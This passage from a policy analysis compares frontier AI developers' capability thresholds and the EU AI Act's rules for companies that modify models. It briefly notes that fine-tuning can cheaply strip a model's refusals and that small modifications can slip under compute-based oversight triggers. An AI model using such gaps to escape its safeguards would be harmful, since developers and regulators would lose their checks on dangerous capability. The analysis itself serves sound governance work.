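The gpt-oss study offers some support for this presumption. Even expensive, deliberately malicious fine-tuning left the model below o3 on most tests, so a modest commercial project is unlikely to push it over a threshold. The presumption is weaker for a model that starts just below the High threshold, since a small gain could push it over. It is also weaker when the new training covers virology or hacking, which should itself be a reason to suspect an increase in capability.

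OpenAI wrote the footnote about models it modifies itself. It can rerun its tests if something looks wrong, and it knows exactly what went into the training. A downstream firm that relies on the same presumption usually has neither advantage.

No such presumption applies to a model that has reached High. OpenAI would need to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of releasing the weights. Its usual arguments would be hard to make because other people can train away the refusals, and OpenAI can't monitor or vet those people once they have their own copies.

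Google fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. After training the model further, Google checks for a material change in capability, based on the model's origin, size, input types, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run a lighter version of its dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment if the model has meaningfully improved and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

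This is probably the better approach for a downstream modifier, provided that the lighter dangerous-capability tests, which are optional in Google's procedure, are made mandatory. A firm that trains a model on virology may see hardly any change in its general benchmark scores, so those tests would be the most likely to detect an increase in dangerous capability. Both developers base their rules on changes in capability, while some laws base theirs on how much compute the modifier used.

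Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards and reach a model's critical capabilities. But its framework allows it to relax its protection of the weights, even for a model at a critical level, if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. It must also find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, and in deciding this it may consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available, as Wallace and colleagues did.

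### DeepSeek's tiers for releasing weights

DeepSeek bases its whole policy on that comparison. On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The company decides separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to release its weights.

For each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the comparison ignores a model's overall ranking, so a mediocre model can still be placed in the top tier for one risk area.

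| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | An analysis against its red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
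| L3 | At least equal to the leading controlled models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

The red lines are risk levels that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

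DeepSeek tests every model it plans to release openly with the protections on its servers switched off, because those protections don't come with the download. This is closer to what an outsider would have than a test of the hosted service, but it is milder than what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. A model without server filters may still refuse requests, so this test doesn't show what the model would do after someone trained the refusals away.

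The same difficulty affects another part of DeepSeek's assessment. DeepSeek considers what a model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. For example, 刘 explains that a model that can deceive people may have no inclination to do so. That inclination is useful evidence for a hosted model, but with open weights it describes only the version that DeepSeek releases, since someone modifying the model can change its behavior much more cheaply than they can build the underlying ability.

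Because the tiers are relative, their thresholds rise as stronger open models are released. If DeepSeek releases an L2 model that becomes the strongest open model in cybersecurity, a later model that is slightly weaker counts as L1 and does not need the committee's approval. This is reasonable if the only concern is what the new release adds, but it does not address the gradual accumulation that worried Wallace and colleagues, except where the red-line analysis for L2 and L3 stops a release.

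ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models. DeepSeek does promise to state in each model card, the document that accompanies a release, which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. A company that downloads an L3 model would learn from the card that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient, but might not learn how large it was. If the company planned to train the model further on security work, it would need to know the size of the margin to judge how much room it left for that training.

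## A deployer that writes its own thresholds: Microsoft

Microsoft appears at several points in the supply chain. It sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through Foundry, its platform for developers. It builds some of these models into its products, modifies others, and trains models itself. MAI-Thinking-1, its general-purpose reasoning model, reached public preview in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

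Microsoft also gained a formal role in OpenAI's releases. In 2021 the two companies set up a review process for a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability thresholds at which the board would review a model before its first release or a downstream deployment. The board reviewed GPT-4, among other models. An ordinary API customer has no such influence. But in 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first and later confirmed it.

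Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised in February 2026, doesn't mention the board. It sets Microsoft's own thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation but is still working out how to assess them. The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops, so a GPT model that Microsoft only hosts would probably not get a second rating to compare with OpenAI's.

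Microsoft reviews its products separately. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, the developers' tests included resistance to jailbreaks and injected instructions. The agent must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. The bank needed tests and limits like these for its assistant, and they don't produce a capability rating.

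### From screening to release

Microsoft first screens a model with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, which uses benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft regards these abilities as precursors of the dangerous capabilities. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a benchmark on which every leading model scores near 100% would not show much improvement.

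Microsoft does this screening during and after initial training, after later training stages, and before deployment. A model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to a deeper assessment, but Microsoft does not publish a cutoff score.

This saves effort on the many models that Microsoft designs for speed rather than advanced ability, but it could miss a model with one narrow dangerous skill, such as virology. Microsoft intends to replace some of the general benchmarks with direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

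In the deeper assessment, testers try to bring out the most a model can do. They may fine-tune it, connect it to tools or have several agents work together, and they extrapolate from their own resources to those of the attackers in the threat model. They also record their assumptions and any doubts about the test methods. Microsoft then rates each capability low, medium, high or critical. Slightly shortened, the levels for weapons and cyberattacks are these:

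| Rating | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The model does not answer questions about such attacks, or gives only public information | The model helps gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Medium | It gives some help to an expert with PhD-level education who is developing a known threat | It partly automates the planning of low-level attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled person |
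| High | It gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person, such as one with a STEM education, with a known threat | It gives meaningful help to a person of low to medium skill with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Critical | It gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known threat | It gives meaningful help to a low-skilled person in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |

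Microsoft's medium level covers an experienced virologist working on a known pathogen, a case that has no label in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The low level is less clear, because a model that knows a great deal about pathogens but refuses every question about them would fit its description. Microsoft's testers might remove the refusals through fine-tuning, but the definition doesn't require them to.

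If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and then rates it again. The safeguards can include refusals, monitoring, a gradual release to trusted users and stronger protection of the weights. Microsoft deploys the model only if every rating is then low or medium. It promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough. Executives make the final decision based on a recommendation, which must also include an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

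Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI doesn't lower a model's rating when its safeguards work. Suppose a model can give a biology graduate meaningful help with a known weapon, and its safeguards hold up in testing. OpenAI would release it with a High rating, while Microsoft would release it with a medium or low one. A customer that plans to fine-tune the model needs to know its pre-safeguard rating, because fine-tuning may weaken the safeguards.

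Microsoft repeats the screening at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning methods and tools. XBOW got much more out of GPT-5 than other models without OpenAI changing GPT-5, and a regular retest has some chance of detecting such an improvement. Microsoft also repeats the deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk changes materially, for instance because customers can now fine-tune it.

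### When Microsoft retrains another company's model

Microsoft also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than one third of the computation used to train the original. It often can't know the original figure for another company's model, and in that case its threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The European Commission's guidance on the EU AI Act uses the same fraction. Microsoft says in its transparency report that the 2026 revision did not reflect shifts in operational policy, although the framework's change log lists the fine-tuning definition as an addition.

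The default is cautious for the largest models. If the original training took 10²⁶ operations, a third would be 3.3 × 10²⁵. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it screens the model after a tenth as much fine-tuning, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Even the default trigger is far more compute than most fine-tuning uses. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If Microsoft trained a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of virology papers, it would use about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. It would need about 5,600 times as much text to reach the default trigger.

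Malicious fine-tuning could also stay below the trigger. A million dollars would buy about 7 × 10²³ operations, or about a fifth of the default, assuming a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. OpenAI's researchers assumed a budget of at least that size when they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible.

Microsoft also repeats the deeper assessment after "significant fine-tuning that might affect tracked high-risk capabilities", with no minimum amount of computation, so this rule could cover smaller projects. However, it applies only to models that have already had a deeper assessment. If Microsoft had never done one on another company's model, a small virology project that fine-tuned that model could fall outside both rules.

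The second rule matters for Microsoft's own models. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes Frontier Tuning, a service that adapts these models to a customer's institutional knowledge. A version tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times as efficient. If a vaccine maker used the service, Microsoft would have to judge whether the tuning might affect the model's ability to help with biological weapons, even if the tuning took very little computation.

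Some custom projects also go through Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program, which handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% were custom systems for customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. A case qualifies if the system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Those criteria suit a system that helps decide who gets medical care, but they don't specifically address whether an AI laboratory assistant could help someone make a weapon.

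### What customers receive

Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification along with information about its abilities, limits and evaluations, but may leave out details that are commercially sensitive or would help attackers. Its customer documentation also covers prohibited uses, safeguards and remaining risks customers should test for.

Microsoft's documentation could list tasks that a model consistently fails and would have to complete to deserve a high or critical rating. Microsoft gives such a list only as an example, but it may be the most useful item for a company that builds agents. Suppose Microsoft reported that a model never managed to move from one machine to another in a simulated network. A security company could run that test with its own scaffold. If its agent succeeded, the company would know that part of the case for the lower rating no longer held for its product,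 and it could tell Microsoft.

Microsoft also gives customers tools for testing the finished product. One of them, ASSERT, turns a written policy for an agent into repeatable tests. Since January 2026, Microsoft has published 20 cards about its applications and platforms. The cards describe what each product does and what the customer should do to use it responsibly.

### What four companies mean by their labels

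A company that buys models from several developers may want to compare their ratings. Google's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for novel weapons and one for all others. For biology, the companies' definitions compare as follows:

| Threshold | Actor who gets help | Baseline | Harm |
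| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft: high | An expert with a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person with a known one | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | A threat to national security or large-scale public safety, with no number |
| OpenAI: High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | The tools of 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
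| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Severe" harm, with no number |
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree | None given | Potentially catastrophic damage, with no number |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | The best AI models of 2023 | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |

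A biology graduate may well fit both OpenAI's "novice" and Microsoft's "medium-skilled" categories. Microsoft's low-skilled person knows even less, and Microsoft would rate a model critical if it significantly lowered the barriers to a known weapon for that person. Under OpenAI's definitions, the same ability would count toward High, because Critical requires either a new threat or a model that can complete the work without people. For an expert working on a new threat, meaningful help can be enough for a high rating at Microsoft, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires the threat to be highly dangerous.

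The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of actor. Suppose 5 out of 100 biology graduates could complete a laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 30 with today's best open-weight model, and 33 with a new model. OpenAI would compare the 33 with the 5 and see a large increase. Microsoft would also compare the 33 with the 30, and might choose a lower rating as a result. If someone then released a better open-weight model, Microsoft's rating could fall further even though the rated model hadn't changed.

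Microsoft's baseline is closer to what a downstream firm usually wants to know, but it lets small increases add up unnoticed, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

Google also has a lower level, called a Tracked Capability Level, for models that could contribute to "significant but not severe" harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A model below Google's critical level can therefore still need safeguards and a review of the remaining risk.

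Definitions can also change within a single company. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined its novel weapons threshold as helping moderately resourced teams with expert support cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May to match its threat model better. The current version includes harm on the scale of COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists. Because the threshold now requires less harm but a more specific ability, a finding from April can't simply carry over to July.

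Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not implement the required safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from the pause commitments and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

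For cybersecurity, the definitions have even less in common:

| Threshold | Actor who gets help | Baseline | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft: high | A person of low to medium skill | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI: High | None specified | None given | The same floor as for biology |
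| Google: Cyber uplift level 1 | None specified | No generative AI | "Severe" harm from high-impact attacks, with no number |
| Anthropic | No cybersecurity threshold in this policy | | |

Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offense and which it published to meet a California law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member company has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and testing thresholds for these threats can be difficult.

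A buyer who assumes that "below High" at OpenAI means "below high" at Microsoft could be badly wrong, as XBOW's agent illustrates. The agent ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI rated below High. If it let someone with little skill find and exploit major vulnerabilities, it would appear to match one of Microsoft's descriptions of *critical*. XBOW's published results don't establish whether it did, and even if it did, Microsoft might have chosen a lower rating after considering what other tools could already do.

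### The same wording with a lower harm floor

In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has the same title as Microsoft's framework but uses numbered tiers. Tier 2 for biology repeats the definition of High, including the novice and the 2021 baseline. Tier 2 for cybersecurity also repeats the definition of High, but adds that the model gives substantial help to small organizations.

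Microsoft's newer framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. This minimum level of harm is much lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

Suppose a model could help a biology graduate make a known chemical agent that might kill 200 people in a train station. That harm is below the floor in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could argue that the ability does not count toward High. The same harm is well above the floor in the newer framework, so the ability could count toward Tier 2. A customer that saw only the shared definition could not tell which finding OpenAI had made.

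In practice, the same model will often reach both levels, because knowledge that helps someone make one agent may also help them make a more dangerous one. OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices and may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer framework also has a tier below High, called Tier 1, which includes models that give experts minor help. A model that helped the virologist a little would therefore fall under Tier 1.

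OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. A company that builds agents would probably learn more from those conditions than from the tier number, especially if they included a better scaffold or access to new tools.

### What a smaller firm could copy

A small firm could quickly copy Microsoft's definitions, but applying them would be much harder. Microsoft has testing staff, outside partners and infrastructure that a startup renting a model through an API lacks. Its internal AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and over the past year the company has also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has formal agreements with US and British government testers, and it runs the servers on which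 it deploys its models.

Smaller AI companies have nonetheless published policies. METR lists those of Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere alongside those of much larger developers. But copying an existing policy wouldn't guarantee a good one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers and found many vague commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice from these frameworks would score only 54%, three times the median score.

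METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones. It starts with inexpensive tests. The developer may treat its model as safe from catastrophic risks if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below chosen limits on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below chosen limits on inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
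- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the limits blank and supplies scores for reference. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. METR recommends setting the limits for the dangerous-capability tests significantly below the scores of both human experts and the reference models, because a simple benchmark is only a rough measure of a dangerous ability.

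If any of the three conditions fails, the developer must run more thorough evaluations and add safeguards based on the results. The template keeps much of what larger developers do, including thresholds that trigger action, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, tests every six months, outside review and a commitment to halt if safeguards fall behind. It drops the costly studies of how much a model helps people, and the special safeguards, for models that pass the inexpensive tests. It also lets each developer define the dangerous capabilities, so two firms using the template could define the same threshold differently.

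The condition about training data would be especially useful to a modifier. It has no minimum amount of computation, so it would cover the small virology project, which uses thousands of times less computation than Microsoft's default trigger. The template has no similar condition for training on hacking, so a firm doing that would have to rely on tests such as Cybench, where ARTEMIS's advantage barely showed.

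The template's example limits come from the frontier of early 2024. Many downstream firms would fail the general test immediately, because even the open models of 2025 are well past that point. A firm could choose a newer reference model, preferably one whose developer tested it thoroughly and placed it below the relevant threshold. METR similarly allows a developer to sometimes show that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of an already evaluated model.

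This could work for a firm that fine-tunes a modest open model for insurance claims, but not for one that builds on GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI already rates Critical for cybersecurity. The second firm can skip the inexpensive tests, because a low score wouldn't show that the model lacks the underlying ability, and spend the money on testing whether its customers can get past the safeguards.

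## The EU AI Act: when a company that changes a model becomes its provider

Microsoft voluntarily screens other companies' models that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the original training compute. The European Union (EU) uses the same fraction to help determine whether a company that changes a model takes on legal duties for it.

Those duties come from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI models or products on the EU market. The Act regulates models by how capable they are and products by what people use them for. A company can fall under one set of rules, both or neither. The Act has no equivalent of OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds.

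### Models by capability, products by use

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and go into many products. The company that develops it and puts it on the market is its provider. Under Article 53, providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional obligations. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and under Article 51 this is presumed of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks. Under Article 55, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

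The compute figure creates only a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute, and a provider can argue that its own model isn't among the most advanced. But the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. OpenAI takes the same view when it rates a model's ability before considering refusals. The Commission also expects the bar for this category to rise as models improve, so the category resembles Microsoft's moving baseline more than OpenAI's fixed one from 2021.

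The Act's strictest general rules for products, which it calls AI systems, apply to those that are "high-risk". These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems that serve purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, grading students, deciding who gets credit and controlling borders. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the requirements before selling it.

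| Product | Does the model have systemic risk? | Is the product high-risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory assistant built on a model rated High for biology | Very likely | No, laboratory research is not a listed use |
| Résumé-sorting tool built on a small open model | No | Yes, hiring is a listed use |
| Credit-scoring tool built on GPT-6.2 Sol | Very likely | Yes, credit scoring is a listed use |
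| Parcel help desk built on GPT-6.2 Sol | Very likely | No |

A High rating for biology concerns a model's ability to help with weapons, while Annex III mostly covers decisions that affect people's safety, rights and opportunities. The résumé tool could unfairly reject thousands of applicants even if its model had no capability in biology. The Act's rules for products might not apply to the laboratory assistant at all, because the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research.

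A capability rating doesn't always match the Act's systemic-risk classification. A small model trained heavily on virology might reach High with far less than 10²⁵ training operations. Its provider would have no Article 55 duties unless the Commission designated the model.

### Becoming the provider of a high-risk product

Suppose a bank buys a general chatbot to answer customers' questions and later uses it to score loan applications. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. It would also become the provider if it put its own name on a credit-scoring tool already on the market, or substantially modified one that remained high-risk afterward.

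The chatbot's vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but it might still have to help the bank. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The vendor does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and a sentence in its terms would probably be enough.

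The Omnibus also changed the rule for suppliers of components. A company that provides a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, access and other help it needs to comply, and the rule now explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models don't need such an agreement. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine.

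The Omnibus postponed Article 25 and most of the other rules on high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the Commission was still drafting its guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### The one-third test for models

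The rules for general-purpose models already apply, but the Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

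The Commission chose a relative figure because the compute needed to train on a given amount of text grows with the size of the model. A fixed limit would apply to a company that trained a large model on a modest dataset but not to one that completely reworked a small model. If a company keeps the model the same size, it in effect meets the threshold by training on at least a third as much text as the original developer did.

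A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a default threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the default is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose at roughly 10²³.

Many companies that modify a model will need to use the default, because the documentation Article 53 entitles them to includes the number of parameters but not the training compute or the amount of training data. Developers have to record those two figures for the authorities.

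A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model takes on duties that depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. If the original has no systemic risk, the new provider only has to document its own changes, have a copyright policy for the data it added and summarize that data. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, including evaluations and incident reporting. The Commission's reason is that the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

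Some customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service and never hold the weights. The Commission then decides case by case who modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI might therefore count as having modified it, and the change would fall under OpenAI's existing duties.

### A small fine-tune and a large one

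If a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the training takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The model is presumed to have systemic risk, and a third of its training compute is 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

An insurer fine-tunes this model on 20,000 customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. That takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the original training compute. A larger company continues training the same model on 8 trillion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and other text, which takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

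The costs below assume, as before, that a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

| Project | New tokens | Share of original compute | Approximate cost | Over a third? | Over the default? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer's conversations | 20 million | 0.0001% | $33 | No | No |
| Medium-sized retraining | 4 trillion | 20% | $6.7 million | No | Yes |
| Large retraining | 8 trillion | 40% | $13 million | Yes | Yes |

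The insurer could repeat its project more than 300,000 times before reaching the one-third threshold. The company with the medium-sized project stays below that threshold if it can estimate the original model's compute. Otherwise, its project exceeds the default threshold, and it may have to take on the duties of a frontier developer.

For models without systemic risk, the default can be far stricter than the test it replaces. If a developer trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, training would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier would reach the usual threshold, a third of that, after spending about $830,000 on compute, but would reach the default threshold after spending about $46,000. The extra duties are fairly light, which makes the stricter default less of a concern.

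Compute is harder to count in real projects. If a company modifying a systemic-risk model generates 100 non-public training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a stronger model whose answers it uses as training data. A company can therefore benefit from a model that took a great deal of compute to train while counting only the compute used to generate its answers. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate within 30%, so a company that estimates its modification at 30% of the original model's training compute might be above one third.

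The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional circumstances.

### Changes that take little or no compute

The test works best for a company that retrains a model so extensively that the original documentation no longer describes it. It is a much worse indicator of danger. Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than 20 cents. Even a million dollars, the low end of the attacker's budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, would buy only about an eleventh of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold for the 200-billion-parameter model above.

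Inexpensive changes can also increase a model's abilities. Davidson and colleagues studied techniques for improving a finished model, including fine-tuning and better use of tools. Most of these raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A threshold of 33% of the original training compute would miss nearly all such changes.

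A scaffold uses no training compute. XBOW built a hacking agent around GPT-5 without modifying the model, so the one-third test doesn't apply. The agent is an AI system, but penetration testing isn't among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. XBOW could therefore make GPT-5 much better at breaking into websites without taking on the duties for systemic-risk models or high-risk systems. The systemic-risk duties would stay with OpenAI.

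Small modifications can also add up. If one company retrains a model with 20% of the original compute and another company does the same to the result, neither reaches the one-third threshold, though together they exceed it. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could also pass 10²⁵ after a modification of 2 × 10²⁴, which is less than a third of the original compute. The modified model would have been trained with enough compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk, but apparently no provider would have a duty to assess it.

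The Commission left itself room to deal with such cases, because the test is whether the modification significantly changed the model, and compute is only an indication of that. The Commission could argue that someone who strips the refusals from a dangerous model has significantly changed its systemic risk, however little compute that took. But the FAQ presents the one-third figure as if it were the rule, and a company that relied on it could reasonably complain if the Commission later applied a different one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

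### Whether the developer must pass on a rating

Article 53 requires a model's provider to give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their products. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of product it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the types and maximum size of inputs and outputs
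- the tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data

Nothing on the list is a capability rating or a test result. A company could still argue that it is entitled to the rating, because Article 53 also requires the documentation to give it a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". That would seem to include knowing that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

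However, a separate annex, Annex XI, lists the documentation that authorities can request, and for models with systemic risk that list includes evaluation results. The legislators evidently considered who should see those results and put them on the authorities' list. A developer that withheld its rating would probably have the stronger argument, at least until a court or the Commission decided otherwise.

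Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. But to qualify, they must publish information about how to use the model, which the Commission interprets to include the model's capabilities and limitations.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, deals with ratings more directly. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask companies that sign to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. These tiers are in effect capability thresholds. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

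The chapter covers only models with systemic risk and not the products built on them. But companies that sign recognize that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, the software that others will connect to the model and the computing power available to users. They also agree to:

- leave a safety margin for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for later improvements
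- use safeguards that are robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how they release the model
- keep gathering information about the model's capabilities and effects after its release
- give independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, with an exception for models that are similarly safe to one already assessed

OpenAI's tests with scaffolds and its study of gpt-oss are examples of this kind of work. Giving evaluators access to a version of a model without its refusals could help downstream firms, which usually can't test such a version themselves. An independent laboratory could run it inside a typical agent and publish the results for everyone who builds something similar.

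The information most useful to a company building an agent goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Before release, a developer that has signed the Code sends the office a report on why it considers the risk acceptable. The report includes the developer's assumptions about how others will build the model into products and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. If the report assumed that nobody would run the model for more than 50 million tokens, for example, a company whose agent exceeded that limit could learn from the report that its use fell outside the developer's assessment.

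Samwald and colleagues mention cooperation with downstream companies, which may involve agreements to share information about risk. But this appears in the Code's introductory recitals, where companies "recognise" its importance, and the reporting measures are addressed to the AI Office. In METR's example, the developer publishes summaries of its framework and reports only "as necessary".

EU law therefore gives the strongest rights to information to the companies that may least need a rating. From December 2027, the maker of a credit-scoring tool will be able to demand a written agreement with its model supplier, though a biology rating would hardly help it comply. The company selling the laboratory assistant does need the rating, but has to rely on two words in Article 53 or on what the developer chooses to publish. OpenAI's customers can look up its ratings in the system cards it publishes.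 A customer that doesn't get the documentation it is entitled to under the Act can complain to the AI Office.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. That grace period also covers later versions from the same initial training run.

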